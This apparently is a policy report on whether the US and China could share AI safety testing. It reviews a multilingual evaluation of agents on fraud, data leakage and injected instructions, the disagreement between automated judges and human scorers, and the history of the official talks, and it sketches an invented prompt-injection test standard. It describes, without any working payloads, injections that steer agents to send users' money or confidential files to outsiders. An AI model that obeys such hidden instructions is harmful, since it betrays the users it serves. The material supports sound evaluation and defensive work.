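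For leakage and fraud, the testers used two agents. Model A was a larger closed model and Model B a smaller open-weight one. Each agent tried 156 tasks once in each language:

- In 93 tasks, the user asked for something harmful, such as a fake passport. The agent passed if it refused.
- In 38 tasks, the user made a harmless request, but the agent came across an injected instruction, for example to send the user's money to a stranger. It passed if the injection failed.
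- In 25 tasks, the request was harmless but easy to carry out unsafely, such as posting a list of tweets when one contained a password. The agent passed if it avoided the harm or asked for clarification.

Refusing a harmless request counted as a failure, but an agent that refused everything would still have passed 93 of the 156 tasks, or 60%. That is more than either model achieved in the main results, where the highest overall pass rate was 57%. France's institute concluded that an overall pass rate was extremely difficult to interpret and recommended reporting results separately for each kind of task.

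### Making the conditions the same

The testers took most tasks from public collections, including AgentDojo, and Kenya wrote ten new ones about fraud. Some of the public tasks were meant for chatbots, so the testers changed questions like "how can I do this?" into instructions like "do this for me".

The institutes then translated the tasks into eight languages, mostly by machine at first, and had native speakers check the results. The tools, which are small programs that an agent can use, for instance to search a list of contacts, were harder to translate. The institutes agreed to follow normal programming practice in each language, which often meant translating the data but leaving the names of tools in English.

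Some tools failed because a translator had changed a name in the task but not in the tool. In Telugu, translators wrote people's names in Telugu script in both the task and the tool, but the agents sometimes converted them back to English spelling before searching and found nothing. A Chinese–English test could easily have the same problem if the task gives a name as 张伟 and the agent searches for "Zhang Wei".

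Some of the original collections used a language model to imitate the tools, so an agent could get a different response each time. The testers replaced these imitations with fixed programs. All the tools were simulated, which prevented real damage but made some tasks unrealistic. In the English tests, Model A seemed to notice the simulation at least twice and Model B at least five times.

Singapore ran the main tests itself, using a testing program called Moonshot (not to be confused with the Chinese developer). It then sent the agents' records to the other institutes for scoring. This kept the model settings consistent without requiring nine laboratories to reproduce them.

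Two other language models acted as judges. Their first instructions listed only ways to fail, and some successful outcomes set off failure flags, so the testers rewrote the instructions to define both passes and failures. The judges also had to work out whether each user was malicious, although the testers already knew. France tried a version that left this question out, which seems sensible, since the judges sometimes got it wrong.

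Human annotators also scored every result. Singapore supplied a scoring guide with a built-in calculator and put the judges' verdicts on a separate sheet to avoid influencing the annotators. Australia, Japan and South Korea also checked Singapore's English scores. Even so, some annotators forced unclear cases into "pass" or "fail", while others more readily marked them as impossible to assess.

### Results in Chinese and other languages

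Model A's pass rate averaged about 46% and ranged from 33% to 57% across languages. Model B's averaged 23% and ranged from 14% to 35%. With 156 tasks and one attempt at each, the margin of error for Model A is about eight percentage points either way, so small differences between languages could be due to chance.

Australia's team scored the Mandarin results. The table shows the share of tasks each model passed.

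| Kind of task | Tasks | Model A, English | Model A, Mandarin | Model B, English | Model B, Mandarin |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful request, fraud | 64 | 56% | 38% | 44% | 28% |
| Harmful request, data leakage | 29 | 34% | 17% | 10% | 21% |
| Injected instruction, fraud | 13 | 31% | 8% | 23% | 8% |
| Injected instruction, data leakage | 25 | 84% | 56% | 4% | 20% |
| Harmless but risky request, data leakage | 25 | 72% | 68% | 12% | 48% |

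Weighted by the number of tasks, Model A's overall pass rate was 57% in English and 39% in Mandarin. That gap is probably too large to be due to chance. Model B's rate was 24% in English and 27% in Mandarin, a difference of only four tasks. Its higher Mandarin score on harmless but risky requests is not good evidence that it was more cautious in Mandarin, because its low English score came mainly from failures to use the tools.

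South Korea's team compared English and Korean results task by task. In 50 cases, an agent passed in English and failed in Korean, while in nine it failed in English and passed in Korean. Chance is very unlikely to explain the difference. But Singapore's annotators scored the English runs and South Korea's scored the Korean ones, so stricter scoring in South Korea could explain part of it.

An agent can also look safer in some languages because it is less competent in them. Canada's team found that both agents often completed harmful tasks in English but only partly completed them in Farsi, because their tools failed. The team expected the agents to become less safe in Farsi as their abilities improved. A shared test should therefore report refusals separately from failed attempts to do harm.

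### How far the judges disagreed with people

The larger judge model, Model C, gave judgments that differed from the human annotators' on 15% to 36% of tasks, depending on the language. For the smaller one, Model D, the range was 23% to 41%. Model D's developer claims support only for English, so it was an odd choice for a test in nine languages.

The judges were usually more lenient than people. In one task, a user asked the agent to move money from stolen accounts to a personal account, and the judges classified the request as harmless. In others, the agent began a harmful task and then stopped to ask a question. People counted this as a failure because the agent had partly complied, but some judges passed it.

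An overall pass rate can hide these errors. Percentages from Japan's institute imply the following counts for one agent in English:

| Kind of task | Tasks | Passed by people | Passed by the judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful request | 93 | 46 | 61 |
| Injected instruction | 38 | 25 | 10 |
| Harmless but risky request | 25 | 17 | 17 |
| Total | 156 | 88 | 88 |

The judge's totals match the annotators' exactly, but the two must have disagreed on at least 30 tasks. The judge was too lenient with harmful requests and too strict with injections, and these errors cancelled out in the totals. Anyone checking an automated judge should compare its decisions with the annotators' task by task.

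The disagreement also depended on which agent the judge was assessing. On fraud tasks in Kiswahili, Model D's judgments differed from human judgments on about 22% of Model A's results and 53% of Model B's. Kenya's team thought Model B was harder to judge because it often asked for more information instead of refusing. An error rate measured on an American model might therefore be wrong for a Chinese one.

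In Mandarin, both judges were stricter than people, and disagreement was much higher than in English. Australia's team reports that disagreement on data leakage rose from 20% in English to 52% in Mandarin for Model C, and from 34% to 65% for Model D. The Mandarin figures are above the ranges in the main results, apparently because the team included cases that people had marked as impossible to assess. Two countries would need to agree on how to treat such cases before comparing their judges.

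### The cybersecurity tests

UK AISI, the EU's AI Office and Australia ran the cybersecurity tests on two open-weight models, E and F. The tests were hacking puzzles in which an agent searches for hidden text, with 40 taken from the Cybench benchmark and 79 from InterCode. They measured the models' ability to attack, not their robustness, but they are useful here because several institutes had to reproduce the same conditions.

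The institutes first ran a common baseline to check that their set-ups matched. It allowed ten attempts per puzzle and 2.5 million tokens (the pieces of text a model reads and writes) per attempt. The institutes then changed one setting at a time.

One of these settings was temperature, which controls how much randomness goes into a model's choice of words. When the testers raised it from 0.55 to 1.15, Model E's average score on InterCode fell by about 39%, while Model F's score changed much less. (The report's summary of findings swaps the two models.) Model F had other settings that limited its randomness, so the test conditions differed even when both models had the same temperature. A standard should require testers to report all of these settings.

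Seah and colleagues recommend running a short trial to find good settings for each model before the full test. Two rivals could do this fairly if they agreed on the trial procedure and the effort allowed. Otherwise, each could tune its own model carefully and run the other's on poor settings.

Doubling the token limit to 5 million produced almost no extra successes. More attempts made the results more precise, but the benefit levelled off after about five. On InterCode, Model F solved 45 of the 79 puzzles on some attempts and failed them on others. The leakage and fraud tests allowed only one attempt per task, so many of their individual results may also have been due to chance.

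Faults in the test environment also affected scores. The instructions for one puzzle called a file "encrypt.txt" instead of "encrypt.py", and four of ten attempts failed as a result. In another puzzle, both models failed all ten attempts, and at least one agent could not download a file that opened normally in a web browser. A laboratory behind China's internet filters might encounter more download failures, so including every necessary file in the test environment would be safer.

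### What two rivals could reuse

American and Chinese testers could apply much of the method without trusting each other. They could use the same simulated tools, check translations in both directions and publish results for each kind of task. The Network has also turned some of its experience into general guidance. NAAIMES's *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) recommends always using the same scoring criteria and graders when comparing models, and checking automated scores against human judgments on a representative sample. It allows different prompts and settings when the aim is to find the best a model can do. The guide does not cover tests of agents, but UK AISI expects the members' next guidance to give them particular attention.

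The division of labour would be much harder to copy. Singapore ran the models in the main leakage and fraud tests, and the other institutes relied on its records. Adan and colleagues found that the institutes leading each of the three exercises also ran the models. They found no record of Kenya running a model, although it moved from scoring answers to designing tasks. They argue that taking part in a test does not show that an institute could repeat it on its own.

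A Chinese institute that only scored records from an American laboratory would have to trust that the laboratory had used the right model and left nothing out. An American institute scoring Chinese records would have the same problem. The cybersecurity tests are a better precedent because three institutes ran the models themselves. Both models were openly available, so no developer had to give a foreign government special access.

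The partners also settled many disagreements about harm through discussion. One question was whether unblocking a website is always unsafe. Chinese and American officials might well disagree about that, and neither side would be likely to give way during a test. They would need to agree on the answers in advance or leave such tasks out.

In a post summarised by UK AISI, Canada's institute argues that evaluators should be open about a test's purpose and method but withhold dangerous chemical or biological data and details of jailbreaks. Rivals could accept this more easily than full disclosure, though each would have to take some of the other's results on trust.

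Singapore could help organise joint tests. It has run a multilingual test for nine participants, belongs to the Network with the United States, and works with both countries in SC 42. These contacts do not amount to a mandate to mediate between the two governments. If Singapore ran the models, neither side would have to rely on its rival's laboratory, but both would still have to trust Singapore. Beijing might hesitate because Singapore belongs to the Network, which includes the United States but not China.

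## The official US–China talks on AI, 2023 to 2026

A joint test by American and Chinese laboratories would need permission from both governments. Between 2023 and 2026, the two governments agreed to hold talks on AI, keep humans in control of decisions to use nuclear weapons, and set up a channel to warn each other of AI incidents. They do not appear to have agreed on anything about testing, and the closest they came was a speech in which Bessent said what he expected.

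| Date | Event | Result | Testing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 November 2023 | Biden and Xi meet in the San Francisco area | Both endorse official talks on AI | None reported |
| 14 May 2024 | Officials meet in Geneva | Separate accounts, no joint statement | None reported |
| November 2024 | Biden and Xi meet in Lima | Humans should control decisions to use nuclear weapons | None reported |
| May 2026 | Trump and Xi meet in Beijing | New official talks on AI | Bessent mentions "best practices", but for keeping models away from non-state actors |
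| September 2026 | Trump and Xi meet in Washington | A regular dialogue and an incident channel | None reported |
| 10 November 2026 | Bessent speaks in New York | A statement of American expectations | Bessent expects the two sides to exchange best practices for testing before release |
| 19 November 2026 | Trump and Xi meet in Shenzhen | A Chinese promise of more cooperation, and spoken American accounts | None reported |

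### Unofficial groundwork

American and Chinese experts began discussing AI in national security through the Brookings–Tsinghua dialogue in 2019, four years before their presidents endorsed official talks. According to Brookings, the participants worked discreetly, partly to give the two governments the confidence to discuss these sensitive questions themselves. By early 2024, they had agreed that weapons using AI should comply with international law and operate under human oversight, and that humans must make the final decision to use nuclear weapons.

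In Brookings' *From Geneva* (2026), R. David Edelman, a former US official who takes part in the dialogue, says it appeals to governments because experts can explore ideas in detail and officials can then adopt them or deny any connection with them. He says the dialogue depends on mutual interest rather than trust. Ryan Hass, another American participant, says some meetings seem to achieve nothing and are followed by sudden progress.

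The first six terms the group discussed for its glossary, at a meeting in Munich in February 2024, included autonomous weapons systems, lethality and human-machine interaction. These terms would be little help in drafting a test for chatbots. The International Dialogues on AI Safety, a separate series that began in 2023, bring together AI scientists from China and the West whose expertise is closer to that task. Governments have plenty of experts to consult, as Concordia AI has counted 12 unofficial dialogues between China and the West, according to Jay Kimmel, a former US diplomat who has studied the prospects for official talks.

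### The Geneva meeting

The first official talks took place in Geneva six months after Biden and Xi endorsed them. Geopolitechs' *China Announces New U.S.-China AI Dialogue After Trump Visit* reports that in accounts published afterwards, the US government called the discussion "candid and constructive" and the Chinese government called it "in-depth, professional, and constructive". The two sides announced no joint statement, project or rules. The Biden administration did not hold a second round.

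In *Trump and Xi Should Tackle a Previously Impossible AI Conversation*, Singer (2026) blames a mismatch between the delegations. The United States sent technical experts to discuss the most extreme risks in detail, while China sent foreign policy experts who wanted the United States to lift its export controls. Hass, who once handled China policy in government, calls the meeting "shambolic" and blames poor diplomatic preparation, which left the two sides with different expectations of the agenda. These explanations are compatible, since better preparation would have revealed that China wanted to discuss export controls.

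The two delegations were more alike than Singer's short account suggests. According to Geopolitechs, the Chinese Foreign Ministry's department for North America and Oceania led the Chinese side, but the internet regulator and the industry ministry also took part. Both agencies have links to AI testing in China, so the Chinese side could probably have discussed the subject. The White House National Security Council and the State Department led the American side. More engineers in either delegation would not have helped much as long as the Chinese side's main aim was relief from export controls.

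It is also unclear how far the meeting concerned military AI. Singer gives the American subject as extreme risks and doesn't mention the military. Shortly before the meeting, Brookings expected officials to continue the work of its own dialogue on national security, and it put military uses first among the topics it suggested. Extreme risks and military uses overlap, because either an army or a criminal could use AI to attack a power grid. But the difference matters for testing, because two rivals can much more easily test a chatbot that anyone can buy than a weapon whose abilities they both keep secret.

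The governments also disagreed about the word "standards". China wanted the United Nations at the centre of AI governance, with rules and standards based on broad consensus. The United States avoided terms such as "rules" and "standards" and spoke of building "global consensus". The dispute was about who should govern AI, while engineers from both countries continued to draft technical standards together in SC 42. Still, a US proposal in Geneva for a "testing standard" would have used a word that the US government was wary of.

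Geopolitechs judges the meeting less harshly than Hass does, and sees some value in two rivals discussing AI safety calmly. That may be fair for a first meeting, but a first meeting is mainly useful if it leads to a second, and the next official talks on AI took place more than two years later, under a different American president.

### The nuclear statement

Biden and Xi reached one agreement on AI when they met in Lima in November 2024. The White House announced that both sides had affirmed the need for human control over decisions to use nuclear weapons. The experts in the Brookings–Tsinghua dialogue had already reached the same position. This is a good example of how unofficial talks can prepare for official agreements, though it doesn't prove that the dialogue led to this one.

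The nuclear statement is a poor model for an agreement on testing. A government can promise that humans will decide whether to use nuclear weapons without showing its rival any software. An agreement on testing would have to cover how AI systems behave under attack, and each side would want some evidence of that behavior.

According to Geopolitechs, Trump's administration showed little interest in AI safety talks with China after he returned to office in January 2025, and the two governments focused on chips and computing power.

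### The Beijing summit

Trump and Xi discussed AI again in Beijing in May 2026. On 19 May, Chinese Foreign Ministry spokesperson Guo Jiakun said they had agreed to start a government-to-government dialogue on AI, which the White House had not yet formally announced. *The last Trump-Xi AI talks produced nothing. Round two* (Stan, 2026) notes that the two sides signed nothing on AI.

Trump told Fox News that he wanted some guardrails, but that it was "a little hard" to set them up with a competitor. Bessent was more definite, telling CNBC that the two sides would set up a protocol on best practices to make sure that "non-state actors don't get ahold of these models". That goal concerns the security of the models themselves, such as protecting their parameters from theft, and does not require either country to test whether a model resists jailbreaks or prompt injections.

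Hass argued in July that the two leaders had deliberately raised expectations because they knew they would meet again in September. He wanted officials to agree on the agenda before they met. Few details of the planned dialogue had emerged by September, according to Kimmel.

### Kimmel's poll

Kimmel asked two groups of experts to rate twelve topics for official talks. One group was seven former US officials who had taken part in government dialogues with China under Obama, Trump or Biden, and the other was six people from Track II talks or AI safety. They scored each topic from 1 to 5 for feasibility, meaning the chance that official talks would make meaningful progress, and for value in reducing serious risks. Some of the topics came from the paper by Siddiqui and colleagues.

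Both groups broadly agreed that cooperation would be valuable, but the former officials were much more pessimistic about achieving it. They thought cooperation was more likely than not on only two topics, nuclear risk and the use of new AI models to fix weaknesses in open-source software. The Track II group was more optimistic about nearly every topic.

When Kimmel combined feasibility and value, four topics came out ahead:

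- the risk that AI could help someone build chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or explosive weapons
- biosecurity controls on models
- risks from non-state actors
- nuclear risk

Testing and standards are not among these four topics or the former officials' two favourites. However, serious talks on biological weapons would soon have to cover how to test whether a model helps people make them. Officials could therefore work on test methods under another heading even if standards were rated low as a separate topic.

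A poll of 13 people can't rank twelve topics with any confidence. If one of the seven officials had changed a rating from 2 to 4, the group's average would have risen by nearly 0.3 points, enough to move a topic from 2.9 to 3.1, past the middle of the scale. If the officials' ratings had a standard deviation of one point, the margin of error for their average would be about 0.9 points either way, on a scale only four points wide.

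Even that calculation assumes a random sample, but Kimmel found the participants through his professional contacts and, for the Track II group, referrals. All seven former officials were American, so their answers are poor evidence of what Beijing would accept. The officials' greater pessimism is probably the most reliable finding because it appeared on nearly every topic, though the same few people gave all the answers.

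Kimmel has other reasons for caution. After Nancy Pelosi, then Speaker of the House of Representatives, visited Taiwan in 2022, China suspended several unrelated talks, including those on climate change. In 2015 the two countries agreed not to support hacking to steal trade secrets if the intent was to give their companies an advantage. Neither trusted the other to judge intent, and the agreement was short-lived. An agreement on adversarial testing would be easier to check if it referred to attempts, access and results instead of motives.

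### The September agreement and its two names

AI came up again in talks before the Washington summit. China Daily's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026) reports that the two teams discussed it during economic and trade consultations. Bessent and Chinese Vice Premier He Lifeng led the discussion. *中美人工智慧對話 登場* (2026), from Taiwan's United Daily News, counts this discussion as the first round of the new dialogue.

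The American text is The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Advances a Fair and Reciprocal Relationship with China* (2026), a fact sheet released late on 25 September. As Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, summarises it, the two countries agreed to create:

- a "U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" on risks and benefits, with the next meeting by November
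- a "bilateral communication channel for SI incidents"

The Chinese terms are nearly the same except for the name. Caixin, a Chinese news organisation, summarises them beside an opinion article, Gilad Abiri's *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026). They include a channel for AI-related incidents and a China–US AI Dialogue on risks and benefits, whose next session is in November. Neither summary mentions testing, evaluation or standards.

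The White House also announced that both sides would call AI "super intelligence", or SI, according to The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026). A Chinese Foreign Ministry spokesperson was more guarded, saying on 26 September that China took the American position seriously and respected the American wording, according to CCTV's *外交部发言人就人工智能问题答记者问* (2026). The spokesperson used the ordinary Chinese term for AI throughout the answer.

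The difference in names could cause confusion about which systems to test. Many people use "superintelligence" (SI) for a system far more capable than humans, and no test standard yet covers one. Trump's officials use the word for all AI. If a document on "SI testing" left the term undefined, an American could read it as covering every chatbot, while a Chinese reader might think it covered only the most powerful future models. The drafters could avoid the problem by listing the systems they meant.

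Bessent and He, who now lead the AI talks, are both senior economic officials, so the delegations are better matched than they were in Geneva. But they also negotiate on tariffs, and chips are still the main technology dispute. Kimmel argues that export controls should stay in the economic talks, separate from AI safety, but the economic negotiators now run both sets of talks. This gives the AI talks powerful backers, though it also makes it easier for either side to hold up an exchange on testing because of a trade dispute.

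China called the dialogue an "important pathway" for advancing AI (The Express Tribune, *China says dialogue with US ‘important pathway’ for advancing AI*, 2026). Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official now at the Council on Foreign Relations, thought the modest results in September might already be close to the most that current relations would allow.

### The incident channel

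The incident channel is the most concrete part of the September agreement, but the governments have left most of its details open. Berkowitz notes that it is unclear which incidents would justify using the channel or what each side would tell the other. In mid-November, public statements still did not cover who would staff it or what would happen after an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026).

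In October, VOA, the US government's international broadcaster, asked several American experts what the channel would need. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, described three requirements:

1. Each government must require its own large AI companies to report serious incidents.
2. The two governments must agree on how serious an incident has to be before one warns the other.
3. Each side needs technical staff for the job, possibly from an existing AI safety institute.

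Triolo thought one likely trigger would be an AI agent gaining unauthorised access to websites or other internet resources in either country. Kyle Chan of Brookings expected a higher threshold, such as an accidental cyberattack that shut down a hospital. If a test escaped its sandbox and entered a foreign company's website without doing damage, it could require a warning through the channel under Triolo's threshold but probably not under Chan's.

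The first requirement would be hard to meet in time, because a company can learn of an incident after the victim does, as OpenAI did in the Hugging Face case. If the victim had been Chinese, Washington could not have relied on OpenAI for an early warning, however good the telephone line between the two governments was.

A working channel can also go unused. Kimmel recalls that during the 2023 dispute over a Chinese balloon that crossed the United States, the US defence secretary tried to reach his counterpart on a crisis line, and the Chinese military did not connect the call. Citing Reuters, VOA (2026) reported that the AI channel was not yet operational as of mid-November 2026 and that the governments still relied largely on direct contact between senior officials.

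The channel could make testing more useful, though it would not require either side to test its models. Engineers who receive an incident report need to know which model was involved, what it had access to and which safeguards were on, and a test report should also include these details.

### What Bessent said about testing

The Straits Times reports that Bessent, in prepared remarks to the National Committee on US-China Relations in New York on 10 November, said the two sides expected "to exchange best practices for evaluating and testing advanced models before their release", as well as practices for keeping humans in command of the technology. In the same speech, he said they had "agreed" to establish the alert channel, but used "expect" for the exchange on testing.

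Two other versions of his statement were less careful, and readers could easily think from either that China had already agreed. A summary above the Straits Times article, labelled as AI-generated, said the dialogue "will share testing methods". VOA wrote that the two sides would use the Shenzhen talks to work out how to share test methods.

The Chinese account on Phoenix Television's website, 凤凰网's *贝森特：美方将在深圳APEC会议期间同中方重点磋商“超级智能* (2026), also says Bessent hoped to exchange *guifan* (规范) for testing large models, rather than "best practices." *Guifan* can mean norms or specifications, and it appears in the Chinese title of China's machine-learning standard, GB/T 42888-2023. The English phrase suggests advice that each side may adopt or ignore. A Chinese official who read *guifan* might bring a national standard and expect an American one in return.

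China's ambassador, Xie Feng, spoke at the same dinner. According to 凤凰网, he called for more cooperation in trade, technology and culture but did not mention testing. Bessent's offer can still be useful, especially because he leads the talks. But he named no institutes, models or methods in his reported remarks, so it is hard to tell whether he meant a working session between testers or a set of presentations.

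### The Shenzhen meeting

The two countries were still arguing about chips when Trump and Xi met. On 16 November, the US Commerce Department tightened limits on China's access to advanced AI chips, including those in overseas data centres. Mint's *Trump, Xi Agreed on AI Curb in Military Action, Bessent Says* reports that Bessent's department and the National Security Council had directed and written the rule. Bessent, who was responsible for AI safety talks with China, was therefore also helping to restrict its chips. Chinese officials could easily have revived the complaint they made in Geneva.

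The leaders talked for about an hour on 19 November, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*. China's account included a pledge of greater cooperation on AI. The United States had not published its own by the next day, according to NDTV's *Xi Jinping Leans On Trump As China Seeks To Contain Chip War*.

Most of what is known about the American version comes from remarks by Trump and Bessent. On 20 November, Trump told reporters that he and Xi had agreed on "joint guardrails", but KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026) reports that he did not say what they would be or when the two sides would negotiate them. At the Shenzhen summit, he had said that the United States opposed "any form of globalist regulation" of AI. Any guardrails he accepts are therefore likely to be voluntary or very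 general.

Bessent told CNBC the same day that the leaders had reached an agreement on military AI. The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* quotes him describing it in three ways: humans should be involved in "any military decisions that SI makes", AI should not be autonomous in "major military actions", and no "major military operation" should begin without a human. The first version would cover a drone that chooses its own route, but the third might not cover one that chooses its own target. VOA reported that the agreement did not appear in any written statement, so nobody outside the talks can tell which version China accepted, or whether it accepted any of them in those words.

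In the reported parts of the interview, Bessent did not mention the exchange on testing that he had been expecting ten days earlier. This does not mean the exchange had failed, since the technical dialogue was a separate meeting. United Daily News reported around 21 November that both sides had confirmed the dialogue for 27 November, though other published reports do not seem to confirm the date. Their teams had been discussing the agenda and participants in person and online.

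There also seems to be no public account of the dialogue as of 4 December 2026. Officials may have met without announcing it, so it is unclear whether the dialogue took place, who attended, or whether anyone discussed testing or wrote anything down. Abiri, writing three days before the reported date, treated developers' duties before release as a subject the two governments had yet to take up. Trump and Xi are due to meet again in December at the G20 summit in Miami.

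## How a shared testing standard could be drafted and used in the talks

Siddiqui and colleagues based their proposal for US–China discussions of testing standards on 30 Chinese and 14 American documents, which they read in the original languages. They worked from an adapted version of AGORA, an archive of AI governance texts, and rated how much the two countries overlapped in the risks they recognised and in how they governed AI. The overlap was strong on reliability and moderate on robustness and adversarial testing.

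Ratings like these depend partly on who reads the documents. Suppose two readers each decide which of the 44 documents call for adversarial testing. Both say yes to 10 and no to 24, and they disagree on the other 10, with each saying yes to five. They agree on 77% of the documents, but two people who said yes at random, as often as these readers did, would agree on 55%. Researchers often publish a statistic that corrects for chance agreement. Siddiqui and colleagues don't report one, and a different pair of readers might have rated a "moderate" document "strong" or "weak".

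The documents also date from 2024 or earlier, and one of the American ones, Biden's executive order, is no longer in force. China's position has changed too. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities of the Coming U.S.-China AI* notes that the second version of TC260's AI Safety Governance Framework, from September 2025, covers loss of control and the misuse of AI for cyberattacks and for chemical, biological and nuclear weapons. The ratings are decent evidence that testing is worth raising, but weaker evidence that the two governments agree about it now.

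Siddiqui and colleagues recommend holding the discussions in ISO or in a new forum and limiting them to the safety of commercial products. Most later proposals for the official talks start with more dangerous subjects.

### Product safety or extreme risks

Singer wants the two governments to begin with tests for the most extreme risks. He compares these to crash tests for cars, except that a model keeps changing after release as developers update it and users discover new abilities. He would let the two sides discuss how to organise red teams, but not reveal how they prompt models to disclose sensitive data or share specialist knowledge in fields such as biology. He would also have the US government work closely with American developers, so that officials don't accidentally give away company or national security secrets.

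*China, US can compete and cooperate on AI* (Castro, 2025) gives a reason to leave ordinary products out of the talks. If a self-driving car malfunctions in Shenzhen or San Francisco, the damage is local, and each country can handle it through its own regulations and liability system. A model that makes it easy to design a biological weapon, however, endangers people everywhere. On this view, talks about product safety would use scarce diplomatic time on problems each country can solve alone.

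A standard for extreme risks is hard to write without revealing sensitive information. To test whether a model can help design a pathogen, testers have to specify what would count as help. Sheehan (2026), in *A Path Forward on AI Safety for the United States and China*, describes a "fine line" between working out how to test for a capability and working out how to build it. If a technique would make a model 25% safer and 2% more capable, he would probably want even an adversary to adopt it. This principle is sensible but hard to apply, because nobody can reliably measure either percentage. If technical exchanges prove too risky, he suggests discussing broader approaches to testing, which would be safer but would not produce a method that two laboratories could follow.

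Much of the American expertise is also secret. Asia Society reports that the National Nuclear Security Administration, part of the Energy Department, has assessed Anthropic's models for nuclear and radiological risks in a Top Secret environment since April 2024. Asia Society still thinks that chemical, biological and nuclear misuse may be the easiest subject for an early technical exchange, because neither country wants third parties to gain such abilities. The experts in Kimmel's poll also rated the subject highly. This is a good reason for officials to discuss the danger, but the details of the tests would still be hard to share.

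The standard's scope largely determines who can take part. The engineers who already meet in SC 42 could write a product standard in the open, and the American export exemption for standards work would probably cover them. If the talks covered extreme risks, security agencies would have to clear what each side said, and the outcome would more likely be a confidential understanding than a text that outsiders can correct. The governments could do both, with senior officials discussing extreme risks while engineers write a standard on a more routine subject.

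Prompt injection would be a good choice for the duller subject. Castro's point about borders is weaker here than for cars, because an attacker in one country can easily send a document to an agent in another. MacCarthy and Schonander (2026), in *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks*, also see no sharp line between reliability and security. Their short list of risks for the talks includes cyberattacks and weapons, as well as hallucinations, defective code and mistaken recommendations that could do catastrophic harm to critical infrastructure. Rules for counting attempts and checking judges would also apply to more dangerous tests later.

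### Exchange or negotiation

MacCarthy and Schonander propose that technical experts from both countries meet regularly to exchange information, without trading concessions. A central subject would be how to test models for risks before release, including by red teaming. They cite as a precedent the 2024 statement on keeping humans in control of nuclear weapons. The two governments negotiated when to announce it, but each had its own reasons for keeping humans in control.

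Sheehan calls a similar approach "AI safety in parallel". Each country would make its models safer for its own security, whatever the other does. If Chinese officials only want to trade safety measures for looser chip controls, he thinks the Americans should walk away.

Paul Triolo has suggested that the two governments define "red lines" around subjects such as AI-enabled cyber operations, biosecurity and model theft. MacCarthy and Schonander, who quote his suggestion, think this is too ambitious for the next phase of the talks and would leave it until the two sides have rebuilt some trust. Some of these red lines would need a test standard anyway, since the governments would have to agree on how to tell whether a model had crossed one.

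Chris McGuire is more pessimistic than MacCarthy and Schonander suggest when they present him as someone who would make limits on AI development a goal of the talks. He writes in *How Trump Should Approach AI Talks With China* that Beijing is "extremely unlikely" to accept meaningful constraints while it believes it can catch up, and that nobody could verify an agreement if it did. He would allow a dialogue confined to safety, but combine it with much tighter export controls so that China eventually has more reason to negotiate. He also expects Chinese officials to treat any limit on their country's AI capabilities as arms control, which they distrust. That objection mostly doesn't apply to a standard for running a test, which limits nobody's capabilities, but his point about verification still does.

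R Street Institute's *AI Dialogue with China* gives a related warning that finance ministries are the wrong negotiators and might agree to too much, producing formal frameworks, binding commitments and "verifiable metrics" because these look like summit deliverables. This concern is relevant because the US Treasury leads the talks. But the think tank does not object to voluntary norms, and a testing standard could be one if it had no pass mark and neither government promised to hold back a model because of a score.

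Most of these proposals are American. One reason, according to Xiao (2026) in *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust*, is that Beijing had not yet published a clear agenda of its own. Xiao, deputy director of Tsinghua CISS, thinks the two countries could converge on evaluation methods and on what each expects developers to test before release. She proposes a joint technical working group that meets regularly.

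Cai Cuihong's conditions, as AI Safety in China summarises them, would also allow a shared standard. She wants exchanges on evaluation and red teaming to be reciprocal and limited to high-risk issues, and she warns against using AI security as an excuse to treat civilian AI as a security matter. According to a column in Jewish World Review, China already takes the risks seriously, but its officials are hard to persuade that AI safety is not a way to hold China back. A finished American draft would probably confirm that suspicion, so both sides should write the first version together.

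Either side could also use the talks to delay. In *How Trump and Xi Can Do AI Safety*, Kimmel reports the hawks' complaint that drawn-out negotiations preserve the status quo, and adds that both governments may have reasons to talk and do nothing. Delay matters less with a testing standard than with a treaty, because neither government would suspend its own rules, tests or export controls in the meantime. If each stage has a date, and each laboratory may publish its own results when that date passes, a partner who stalls wastes little more than a few engineers' time.

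### Who would do the work

According to Asia Society, both governments suffer from an "expertise-authority gap": the people who know how to test advanced models are mostly not the people with the authority to make policy. CAISI has more evaluation expertise than any other part of the US government, but no power over releases. Its nearest Chinese counterpart, the China AI Safety and Development Association (CnAISDA), is a network of institutions rather than a government agency. It does no testing itself, although some of its members do, including Shanghai AI Lab. Another member, the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, is on the US Entity List, which would make its participation awkward.

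Trying out a testing method requires less authority than enforcing one. To start a trial, Bessent and He Lifeng would only need to name one laboratory each, approve a timetable and say what the laboratories may publish. Asia Society notes that American officials, including those from CAISI, have so far not engaged seriously with China's AI safety researchers, so the two teams might be meeting for the first time.

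The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, an American think tank, has suggested a structure that could accommodate such a project. In *Establishing a U.S.-China AI Risk and Incident Dialogue*, Godek and Elmgren propose a coordinating group with subgroups that include technical officials and people from industry. They model the format on an existing agreement under which the two militaries discuss incidents at sea. Their list of functions begins with shared definitions of risks and incidents. A testing subgroup would fit easily into this structure, and its report form could supply many of the details that an incident notice needs.

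The laboratories would also need somewhere to meet. Xiao writes that opportunities for direct contact are increasingly limited and recommends meeting online or in third countries. She wants researchers to be able to compare methods without fearing that doing so will make later travel harder. Much of the trial described below could happen online, since the two teams mainly exchange files.

### An illustrative standard for a document-reading agent

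The following example standard and all its numbers are invented. It tests an office agent that reads contracts and invoices, summarises them and emails the summary to a colleague. The attacker hides instructions in one of the documents.

| Item | Rule |
|---|---|
| Target | One open-weight model, in agent software that both laboratories share. The agent can open documents, search a folder and send email |
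| Attacker's goal | The agent sends a confidential file to an outside address |
| What the attacker controls | The text of one document, but not the user's request, the tools or the model |
| Access | Black-box and white-box, with separate results |
| Fixed attacks | Ten published attacks, tried on 40 shared tasks, five times in each language combination |
| Adaptive attacks | For each kind of access, four people get ten working days and up to 20,000 practice runs, then submit one attack |
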